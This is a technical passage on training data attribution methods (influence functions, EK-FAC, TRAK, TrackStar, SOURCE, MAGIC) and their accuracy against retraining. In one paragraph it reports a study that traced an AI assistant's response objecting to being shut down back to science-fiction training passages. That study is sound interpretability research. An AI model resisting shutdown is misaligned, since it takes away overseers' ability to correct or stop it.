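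Large networks also have many settings of the parameters that give the same predictions. The loss is flat in those directions, and H has no inverse. In other directions the curvature may be negative, and the formula can then predict movement the wrong way. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, practitioners replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix and add damping:

G + λI, where G = (1/N) Σ_i J_iᵀ H_i J_i

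J_i contains the derivatives of the model's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and H_i contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. With the usual losses, its curvature is never negative, and damping adds positive curvature in the flat directions.

The formula makes a stationarity assumption too. It uses gradients from the final parameters, although the example may have had its main effect much earlier, when the gradients were different. (Methods that follow the training path relax this assumption.)

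### What influence functions estimate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each departure from the theory contributes to the gap between influence functions and retraining. They identified five:

- Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from the one near the trained parameters.
- Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters.
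- The original model had not converged, so further training changes it anyway.
- The formula follows a straight line where the true response is curved.
- The software solves for the inverse Hessian only approximately.

In neural networks, most of the gap came from the different starting point, the damping penalty and the unfinished training. Bae and colleagues argue that these are differences between questions, and that influence functions give a good answer to a question other than the one people usually have in mind. They call that answer the proximal Bregman response function. It is the result of starting from the trained parameters θ_s and minimising

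(1/N) Σ_i D_i(f(θ, x_i), f(θ_s, x_i)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²

Here f(θ, x_i) is the model's output on training input x_i, and ε is now the weight taken away from z, which is 1/N for removal. The Bregman divergence D_i measures how far the new output y has moved from the old output y_s:

D_i(y, y_s) = L_i(y) − L_i(y_s) − ∇L_i(y_s)ᵀ(y − y_s)

For common losses, the first term amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions. The whole objective therefore makes the model worse at z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. The trained model already minimises this objective when ε is zero, so unfinished training no longer affects the result.

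To test this, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and compared the changes in test loss with the influence estimates. The correlations for image classifiers trained on handwritten digits were as follows.

| Network | Retraining from the original initialisation | Continuing from the trained model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
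| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence functions are probably better than their low correlations with retraining suggest, because seed noise limits how well any prediction can match a single retrained model. The close agreement in the last column is harder to dismiss, though the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

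Increasing the damping made the equations easier to solve and the linear approximation more accurate, but it widened the gap between the estimate and the effect of retraining without a penalty. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linear approximation's error.

An estimate of this local response can still help a developer find mislabelled examples, because that task needs only a ranking of suspicious data. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model trained from scratch without some documents would still lie or refuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the Bregman version as a way to avoid its unrealistic assumptions. The Bregman version clarifies what is being estimated, but that quantity is still not the effect of retraining.

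Another possible standard is to train the finished model a little more and measure how sensitive it is to each example. Wei, Padhi and colleagues compared gradient methods with this standard in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2025). Methods that ignore curvature sometimes approximated it well, but their accuracy fell as the further training continued. Influence functions were more stable but, to the researchers' surprise, less accurate.

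### Approximations for large models

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store, so Koh and Liang avoided building it. For each behaviour, they solved for s = H⁻¹∇Y by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. Each multiplication takes about as much computation per example as a gradient. They then took the dot product of s with the gradient of each training example. For a large language model, solving for s can take thousands of steps, and the gradient of each document has one entry per parameter. Four widely used methods reduce this work in different ways.

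| Method | Curvature | Gradients | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignored | Full or compressed | The resistance of other examples |
| EK-FAC | A factored matrix for each layer | Full | Interactions between layers |
| TRAK | Estimated from compressed gradients | Compressed by a random projection | Details lost in the projection |
| TrackStar | Estimated separately for each weight matrix | Compressed, then scaled to equal length | The strength of each example's pull |

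Gradient similarity replaces H with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of ∇Y and ∇L(z), or the cosine of the angle between them. It takes little compute, but gradient directions shared by many documents can dominate the score, even though the rest of the data often constrains the parameters most in those directions.

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It treats each layer separately. In a linear layer, the gradient from one token is the product of the layer's input a and the gradient g at its output. If a and g were statistically independent, the layer's curvature would factor into two much smaller matrices:

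curvature of the layer ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ]

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two factors together have 34 million. The independence assumption is only approximately true. Unlike plain K-FAC, EK-FAC corrects for this by keeping the main directions implied by the factors and remeasuring the curvature along each one.

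*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was a response in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction passage in which a ship's computer called Hal doesn't want its crew to leave, and another highly influential one was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

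This is suggestive evidence that larger models generalise at a more abstract level, but Grosse and colleagues did not remove the passages and retrain. They searched only part of the pretraining data and used only the parameters in one kind of layer. They also calculated influence on the pretrained model, although the response came from a fine-tuned assistant. They checked their approximations against the proximal Bregman response, which they expect to miss large reorganisations of a model during training.

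Two of their findings are reasons not to rely fully on a list of top documents. Influence was spread over many sequences, so the top few accounted for only part of the total. A sequence's influence also fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the query, so the method may miss a document that states the relevant fact in reverse order.

TRAK, from the same work as the linear datamodeling score, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it to a few thousand numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. If two gradients have length 1 and the projection has k dimensions, the error in their dot product is around 1/√k, or 0.016 for k = 4,000. An error of this size is harmless for gradients that point in similar directions, but it can hide a faint similarity between a query and one of many documents that each contribute a little.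 TRAK measures the model's output as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer, and estimates curvature from the compressed gradients. Finally, it multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability that the model gives to the document's tokens, which reduces the scores of documents that the model already predicts well.

TrackStar compresses the gradients separately for each weight matrix, rescales them according to how much training gradients vary in each direction, and then scales every document's gradient to the same length. The last step prevents a few documents with huge gradients from appearing at the top of every ranking. The score ranks documents but doesn't estimate the size of their effects, since a document with a negligible gradient can score as highly as one with a large gradient.

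Software has largely solved the problem of computing such scores. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that can run several of these methods on a 110-billion-parameter model with four processors. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether the scores actually identify the documents that mattered, using data whose contents the researchers controlled.

### Do influential examples carry the property?

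In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained pairs of small language models based on GPT-2. One model in each pair trained on the full corpus, which ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and the other trained on the same corpus without the sentences that had a target property. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then checked whether the training sentences with the highest influence scores had the property.

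They studied world knowledge and four grammatical patterns. One pattern was the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). Removing the relevant sentences from the largest corpus lowered accuracy on this pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For world knowledge, removing sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, along with many that mentioned one, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Only 52 facts in a general corpus and 261 in a Wikipedia corpus met the criterion of being learned only by the full model.

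To rank the sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a sentence's influence on the wrong version of a test item from its influence on the correct version. This should cancel the influence of everything that the two versions share. With the best method for each pattern and the largest general corpus, the share of the top ten that carried the property was up to

- 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars")
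- 51% for words that need a negation and for word order in questions
- 30% for reflexives such as "himself"
- 35% for facts, or 26% with the Wikipedia model.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently weakest. For reflexives and words that need a negation, ranking by the correct sentence alone was not good enough. An investigator with a single surprising output may therefore need to write a matching alternative to get informative scores.

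Many of the other highly ranked sentences looked related to the property. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top ten from K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. The sentences with only one name could be causes, because Nadkarni and colleagues had found that models still learn a good deal about a fact without any documents that mention both names. However, Sindlinger and colleagues worked out the categories of indirect evidence by looking at the results, and they did not retrain without those sentences, so the experiment can't distinguish indirect causes from plausible-looking mistakes.

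The scaling of gradients explains some of the errors. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues had scaled all gradients to the same length, as TrackStar does, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. A list full of fragments is a sign that the scores depend on text length. The study also used one seed per model, so the exact percentages could change with another training run.

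### A benchmark of invented facts

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues used invented facts so that there would be no doubt about where a model had learned them. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on documents about made-up functions, each of which returns one fixed value whatever the input. The names of the functions and values were new tokens, so they could not have appeared in the pretraining data. A second task taught arbitrary rules for sorting objects, for example that a suitcase with a red strap goes to the "Birch" queue.

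For each fact, they wrote between 1 and 50 documents in different styles. They then asked about it in a form that no document used and ranked the documents by attribution score. Recall is the share of a fact's N documents that rank in the top N. With 50 functions, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods did badly throughout.

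Redundancy may not be the only cause of this fall. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. The benchmark also tests for something slightly different from a leave-one-out effect, since it counts each of 50 redundant documents as a correct answer.

Yu and colleagues next added distractors, short lines that copied the form of the question and gave the same answer, but for a different function. TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero at every number of documents, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. TRAK failed largely because of the factor it uses to reduce the scores of well-predicted documents. The model had almost memorised the true documents, so their factor was below 0.01, while the distractors' was about 0.2. This raised the distractors' scores roughly 20-fold relative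 to those of the true documents.

### How averaging buries the evidence

A document's loss is usually the average of the losses on its tokens, so its influence score is an average of token scores. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact in question. Suppose that 3 tokens out of 240 state it and score 1 each, while the rest have random scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The three tokens raise the document's average by 3/240, or 0.0125. Random variation in the average has a standard deviation of 0.2/√240, or 0.013. About one in six unrelated documents would therefore outrank a typical relevant one, and in a large corpus those unrelated documents would far outnumber the relevant ones.

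Averaging only the ten highest token scores makes the difference much clearer. In this example, a relevant document would score about 0.62 and an unrelated one about 0.43, give or take 0.03.

The choice of loss also hides the evidence. For a token to which the model gives probability p, the standard loss is −log p, and the negative log-odds loss is −log(p/(1 − p)). Their gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

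∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

If the model has learned the answer so well that p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth. For an unpredictable word with p = 0.1, it shrinks the gradient only to nine tenths. The standard loss therefore gives the least weight to what the model has learned best. In principle the inverse Hessian compensates, because the loss also has little curvature where the model is confident. This may help explain why EK-FAC did better than plain gradient similarity, but its approximation evidently compensates only in part.

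Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds gradients for the training documents and averaged only the top ten token scores, without needing a new estimate of curvature. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. The top ten tokens alone raised it to 0.30, log-odds alone to 0.35, and both together to 1.00. Six methods had used the standard loss and allow scores for single tokens. The combination raised each one's recall, averaged over all the tasks, by between 35 points (TrackStar) and 72 points (gradient similarity). The table gives the average recall of some of these methods before and after the changes.

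| Method | Invented functions | With distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| TRAK (no token scores) | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

TRAK's random projection mixes all the tokens of a document, so Yu and colleagues could only remove the factor for well-predicted documents. This recovered some of the recall lost to distractors but did little otherwise. Widening the projection from 4,000 to about 127,000 dimensions helped more. It raised TRAK's original recall on the invented functions from 0.36 to 0.76, so the narrower projection had been discarding useful information.

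The changes worked less well for the sorting rules, where the evidence is spread over more words. The right number of tokens to average depends on the data, and an investigator with no known answers to test against has no obvious way to choose it. All the questions in the benchmark also had one-token answers, whereas a response in which a model lies or refuses can be long.

### What word matching can and cannot show

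BM25, a search method from the 1990s, outperformed nearly every gradient method in its original form on this benchmark. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for document length. It ranked thousands of documents in seconds on an ordinary processor, while EK-FAC took 39 hours on a graphics processor for 5,000 documents.

The task suited BM25 because each invented function had a unique name that appeared in both its own documents and the question. The results of Sindlinger and colleagues show that BM25's success depends on such clues. For reflexives, where the correct and incorrect sentences differ in a word like "himself", every sentence in BM25's top ten had the property being tested. BM25 did worse than the best gradient method on facts, where comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" reduces the search to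 sentences about France.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) took the 20 training passages that a method ranked highest for a generated sentence, updated the model once on those passages, and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed. This test doesn't depend on whether a passage states a fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia text, the average change was 68% with BM25's passages, 10% with TrackStar's and 9% with random ones. For a model trained on novels, where the aim was to trace style, BM25's passages changed the probability by 104% and random ones by 43%. The researchers' own method trains the model towards and away from the generated text and looks for the training passages whose loss changes most. For the novels model, its passages changed the probability by 471%. However,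 the test measures the effect of one extra update on the passages, not the effect of leaving them out of training.

BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would give the same ranking whether the model had learned the fact, had not learned it, or had random parameters. A good result therefore shows that the text contains the evidence and that a gradient method with lower recall has failed to extract it, but it can't show that the model relied on the documents.

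Retraining results from Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference. They fine-tuned a small model on 1.56 million examples, each labelled with the facts it states, and picked 50 facts that the model had learned. They then removed 11,522 examples, under 1% of the data, and trained again. Removing every example labelled as stating one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 9 points. Removing BM25's selection, which included 76% of those examples, lowered accuracy by 15 points.

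Gradient methods found examples that mattered more, although they included far fewer of the labelled ones. Removing EK-FAC's original selection lowered accuracy by 30 points. When EK-FAC used log-odds gradients and the top ten tokens, removing its selection lowered accuracy by 46 points, although that selection included only 28% of the labelled examples. For TRAK, log-odds gradients alone increased the drop from 8 points to 40. These figures are averages over eight retraining seeds, and Yu and colleagues compared each run with a new model trained on the full data with the same seed.

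Part of the larger effect was not specific to the 50 facts. Removing the examples selected with the improved EK-FAC also lowered accuracy by about 14 points on other facts of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces, but hardly affected facts of different types. The selection apparently included examples that teach the model what sort of answer to give, which a search for statements of a particular fact isn't designed to find.

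## Effects that change during training

An influence function gives a document the same score whether the model trained on it in the first hour or the last. A single score of this kind relies on stationarity, a word that covers three different assumptions:

- The data distribution stays the same throughout training.
- An example's effect doesn't depend on when the model trains on it.
- An effect measured at one checkpoint also holds at another.

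Training in stages violates the assumption that all the training data share one distribution, because pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and preference pairs come from different sources. An analyst who computes influence functions on all the data together assumes that the final parameters are optimal for every stage, but fine-tuning may have partly erased what the model learned in pretraining.

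The effect of a training example can depend on when the model sees it, even if the data distribution stays constant. The Pythia models were trained on shuffled data, yet at the end of the first pass, the data they had seen most recently still had the strongest effect. Influence functions and TRAK ignore timing, while datamodels average over it if each run shuffles the data afresh. Difference-in-differences estimates a separate effect for each training step at each later checkpoint, so it allows effects to vary with both. Grosse and colleagues, by contrast, relied on effects carrying over between checkpoints when they used a pretrained model's gradients to explain a response from a fine-tuned assistant.

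Methods that follow the training run step by step relax the assumptions about timing and checkpoints, and they can handle data that changes on a fixed schedule. But as Rege points out, they still assume that the data source doesn't react to the model, which is false when the model generates its own training data.

### Following one example through later updates

Suppose training lasts T steps, and z is one of b examples in the batch at step t. Remove the gradient of z from that one update and leave everything else alone, including the seed and the later batches. The original update moved the parameters by −(η_t/b)∇L(z, θ_t) on account of z, so without it they end up in a slightly different place:

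δ_{t+1} = (η_t/b) ∇L(z, θ_t)

The next update starts from θ + δ instead of θ. Its gradient therefore differs by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. Subtracting the original update from the altered one gives

δ_{s+1} ≈ δ_s − η_s H_s δ_s = (I − η_s H_s) δ_s

The same thing happens at every later step. The change in the behaviour measure at the end of training is

ΔY ≈ (η_t/b) ∇Y(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t)

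Researchers call this calculation unrolled differentiation. If z appears in several batches, the analyst adds up its contributions. Unlike an influence function, the formula uses z's gradient from when the model trained on it, and it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

With a single parameter, each matrix in the product is a number. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 1, every later update multiplies the difference by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. The table shows how much of the original difference remains for this and other curvatures.

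| Curvature | Factor per update | After 10 updates | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | 110% | 164% |
| −1 | 1.1 | 259% | 11,700% |

Where the curvature is positive, later training brings the parameters closer to the values they would otherwise have had, and where it is negative, each update moves them further away. No real network would follow the linear approximation as far as a 117-fold difference, but the last row helps to explain why a tiny change in the data can lead to a very different model.

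If the curvature changes during training, the factors change with it. Ten updates at a curvature of 1 followed by 40 at 0.1 leave 23% of the difference. With this learning rate, a curvature above 10 makes the factor negative, so the difference changes sign at every update. Above 20, the difference also grows.

A network's loss has different curvatures in different directions, so part of an example's effect can vanish within a few steps while another part lasts for the rest of the run. The learning rate matters as much as the curvature. With a curvature of 1, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves 61% of the difference after 50 updates. This fits the explanation Lesci and colleagues suggested for the Pythia result.

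### When influence functions are the limit

Now suppose that z stays in a dataset of N examples and the model keeps sampling from that dataset. On average, z contributes ηg/N to each update, where g is its gradient. If g and the curvature h stay constant, removing z from K updates changes the single parameter by

(ηg/N) [1 + (1 − ηh) + ⋯ + (1 − ηh)^{K−1}] = (g/Nh) [1 − (1 − ηh)^K]

The influence function predicts a change of g/(Nh). With the same learning rate and a curvature of 1, the true change is 65% of this prediction after 10 updates and 99.5% after 50. In a flatter direction, with a curvature of 0.01, the true change is only 5% of the prediction after 50 updates, so an undamped influence function would overestimate it twentyfold.

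Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. As training continues, the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function plus a component in the directions where the loss is flat. That component depends on the history of the run and may never converge.

The theorem requires the learning rate to shrink, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, and every batch to be drawn independently from the same data. The run must also converge to a local minimum. If it approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the estimated effect grows without limit. Finally, the gradient of z must have no component in the flat directions at the minimum.

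On a network for predicting the strength of concrete, the two estimates had a correlation of about 90% late in training, and they agreed more closely with smaller steps. The flat directions barely affected that network's outputs, so ignoring them made little difference.

Language-model pretraining fits these conditions poorly, because the model often processes each document only once. The influence function can then be badly wrong about a document's effect at the position it actually had in training. In a single pass of 1,000 updates in the one-parameter example, with a curvature of 1, a document's effect averaged over all its possible positions is exactly what the influence function predicts. But the effect is 100 times the prediction for a document in the last batch, and about half the prediction for one seen 50 updates earlier.

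### TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC

Exact unrolling requires the model's parameters at every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model anyone had used exact unrolling on had 300,000 parameters. Several methods make the calculation less demanding by leaving out different parts of it.

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, adds up how much the loss on a test example fell each time the model trained on z. To first order, one update on z lowers the test loss by η_t ∇L(z, θ_t) · ∇L(test, θ_t). Nobody wants to compute this at every step, so the practical version uses a set C of saved checkpoints:

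score of z = Σ_{c ∈ C} η_c ∇L(z, θ_c) · ∇L(test, θ_c)

This takes one gradient per training example per checkpoint, and no Hessian. In the original idea, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the test loss if every batch contains one example and the optimiser is plain gradient descent. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls those conditions unrealistic, because training on one example at a time would be far too slow.

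TracIn measures the immediate effect of each update and leaves out how later updates shrink or amplify it. A document seen 50 updates before the end is credited with its full initial effect, even if only 0.5% of that effect survived. This may suit an analyst asking how the model came to learn something, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the document. Bae and colleagues found that treating the Hessian as zero within an unrolled estimate also made attribution worse.

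Their own method, SOURCE, keeps the later factors but simplifies them. It divides training into segments and assumes that the gradients and the Hessian have constant averages within each one. The K updates of a segment then shrink an earlier difference by a single factor, exp(−ηKσ) in a direction with curvature σ. For a two-stage run, the effect of removing an example from the first stage is roughly

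(1/N₁) ∇Y(θ_T)ᵀ S₂ r₁

where N₁ is the size of the first dataset, r₁ is the influence-style estimate at the end of the first stage, and S₂ is the share of each direction's difference that survives the second stage. Since SOURCE assumes constancy only within a segment, the analyst can use more segments if gradients change quickly, at a higher cost.

The derivation also gives damping a new interpretation: it can approximate the effect of training having limited time to move the parameters. Within one segment, the estimate is close to an influence function with damping of 1/(ηK). In the flat direction above, with a curvature of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.1 and 50 updates, the damping is 0.2. An influence function with this damping multiplies the gradient by 4.8, compared with 4.9 in the exact calculation and 100 without damping.

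Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, so SOURCE needed six times as much compute as an influence function with the same EK-FAC approximation. A variant that needs less compute averages the parameters within each segment, so its compute depends on the number of segments. On models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in stages.

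SOURCE estimates an average over possible batch orders, so it doesn't need a record of when the model trained on each example. It also uses the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, which rules out negative curvature, so in its estimates later training can shrink an effect but never amplify it.

MAGIC makes neither simplification. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiate the behaviour measure with respect to the weight of every training example by working backwards through the recorded run:

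1. Compute the gradient of the behaviour measure at the final parameters.
2. Load the state of the model and optimiser before the last update, along with the batch.
3. Calculate how slightly changing each example's weight in that update would have changed the measure.
4. Carry the gradient back through the update, and repeat for the one before.

The computer stores only a few states at a time and recalculates the others as it needs them. For each behaviour measure, this in practice takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The amount of computation doesn't have to grow with the number of prompts, because a developer can average the log-probability of a refusal over a thousand prompts and treat the result as one measure.

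Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining. With 1% of the data removed, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses of a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. Its accuracy fell as the share of data removed grew towards 20%, because the calculation is a linear approximation.

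These results concern one model with a fixed seed, so seed noise could not lower the correlations as it does in most tests. Ilyas and Engstrom consider fixing the seed the right approach for questions about a particular model. To learn about the training recipe in general, an analyst would have to repeat the calculation over several seeds and average the results.

The training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, and making one smooth can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first, and applying attribution only to the steps that follow, was often enough. This leaves the effects of the data in those first steps unknown.

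| Method | Treatment of later updates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Ignores them | One gradient per example and checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Averages them within segments | An influence function per checkpoint |
| MAGIC | Follows each one | Three to five training runs per behaviour measure |

An analyst with many behaviours to explain may prefer the approach in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024). It also works backwards through training, but it computes each example's effect on the final parameters instead of on one behaviour. Explaining a new behaviour then takes only a dot product for each example. To make the computation feasible, the method approximates the Hessian with products of the training gradients.

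### Following the wrong optimiser

The factor I − ηH applies to plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with the AdamW optimiser. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and updates the parameter in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. Removing an example from one batch changes both averages, which alters later updates even where the curvature is zero.

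In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured errors from misdescribing the training procedure, errors from the straight-line approximation, and numerical noise. Assuming the wrong optimiser caused the largest error of the first kind. Their correction, AdamW-influence, tracks the parameters together with AdamW's two running averages, which takes three times the memory and computation.

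They found an example's true effect by leaving it out of one update and retraining. They did this for 50 examples with each language model and 200 with each image model, then ranked the examples by true effect and by estimated effect. The table gives some of the correlations between the two rankings.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
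| Small image network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but large errors remained at high learning rates. A larger step takes the parameters further from the point where the approximation is accurate, and the errors from successive steps accumulate. On the image networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch near the end of training almost perfectly at every learning rate tested. Its accuracy fell as more updates followed the batch.

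All of these runs lasted fewer than 100 updates. Pretraining takes many thousands, so the GPT-2 figures are weak evidence of how well the method would trace a document from early in pretraining. Lowering the learning rate would make attribution more accurate, but it would also produce a different model from the one the developer wants to explain.

Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. On the image networks, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error. An analyst could use them to discard the least reliable scores before looking at the ranking.

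MAGIC avoids the mismatch because it differentiates through whatever optimiser the developer used. This may partly explain its high accuracy. However, its tests removed groups of examples from the whole run, so the results are not directly comparable.

### Influence that peaks and changes sign

A document can help a model learn something at one stage of training and hinder it at another. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict this from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The theory describes learning as change in a probability distribution over parameter settings. As data accumulates, most of the probability can move abruptly from one region, or phase, to another.

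They measure influence by the covariance of two examples' losses across this distribution. If the settings that do well on example i also do well on example j, giving i more weight should lower the loss on j. During a transition between two phases, the covariance is

average covariance within a phase + p(1 − p)(m_i − m_i′)(m_j − m_j′)

where p is the probability of the old phase, m_i is the average loss on i in the old phase and m_i′ is its average loss in the new one.

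Suppose the losses on examples i and j both fall by 2 between the phases. The last term is then 1 when the phases are equally likely, but only 0.19 when the old phase has a probability of 95%, which produces a peak in the middle of the transition. If the loss on i falls by 2 while the loss on j rises by 2, the term reaches −1, which can outweigh a positive covariance within the phases. Example i then temporarily harms j instead of helping it. The influence can also differ before and after the transition, so a change of sign may be permanent.

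Lee and colleagues checked the prediction on a small linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The data form a hierarchy, and the network learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was learning to tell animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn the sparrow's features. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example made its predictions for the sparrow worse. The influence peaked when each new distinction emerged.

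Retraining without the dog example gave the same pattern, as did an exact mathematical analysis. The close match with the covariance measure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lee and colleagues chose the measure's settings to agree with retraining. But the peaks and sign changes appear in the retraining results, which don't depend on the theory.

They also removed the dog example for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed predictions for the cat the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 improved them the most. They measured these changes during those 100 passes, so the experiment shows when the example affected learning but not how much of the effect lasted.

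Lee and colleagues studied how tokens with different roles influence each other in the 14-million-parameter Pythia language model. Very early in training, opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, each helped the model predict the other. This relationship soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The measurements are correlations between losses, and the researchers did not retrain the model to confirm the reversal.

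The causal evidence is better for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appears in a text and "A" appears again later, the model can predict "B". The influence of such patterns on each other began to grow after about 128 training steps and peaked at around 30,000, consistent with earlier work on when Pythia models develop the internal mechanism for induction. Lee and colleagues then trained a 3-million-parameter model several times, giving induction tokens four times their normal weight for 500 steps that started at a different point in each run.

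| Start of the extra weight | Result |
|---|---|
| Before step 2,000 | Induction developed late or not at all |
| Step 2,000 | Little change in timing |
| Steps 4,000 and 5,000 | Induction developed much sooner |

The mechanism appeared at around step 7,000 without extra weight, and as early as step 5,000 with well-timed extra weight. All the runs had the same initialisation and data order, so the extra weight caused the differences between them. But there was only one run for each starting point, so another seed might shift or blur the boundaries between these periods.

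Methods that add up contributions over a whole run can hide changes of sign. Suppose a set of documents raises the refusal rate by 3 points through its effect early in training and lowers it by 3 points later. TracIn or unrolled differentiation could give the set a score of zero, and removing it from the whole run would leave the rate unchanged. Removing it only from the later part would raise the rate by 3 points. The zero is correct as a total, but a developer might read it as proof that the documents don't matter.

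### Choosing checkpoints and stages

A developer who may later want to trace a behaviour should save the parameters, the optimiser's running averages, the learning rates and the exact order of the batches. With AdamW, the averages triple the size of each checkpoint. If storage is short, one complete state near the start of a stage is enough for exact replay, provided the software gives the same result every time.

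Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss the period of interest. The public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 for Lee and colleagues to see in detail how induction developed, so they trained their own copy and saved it every 100 steps. Saving often early in training, and whenever a behaviour measure starts to change quickly, would have avoided this. An analyst can check whether the spacing is close enough by scoring the same few hundred documents at two neighbouring checkpoints. If the rankings differ greatly, neither checkpoint represents the steps in between, and SOURCE needs a segment boundary there.

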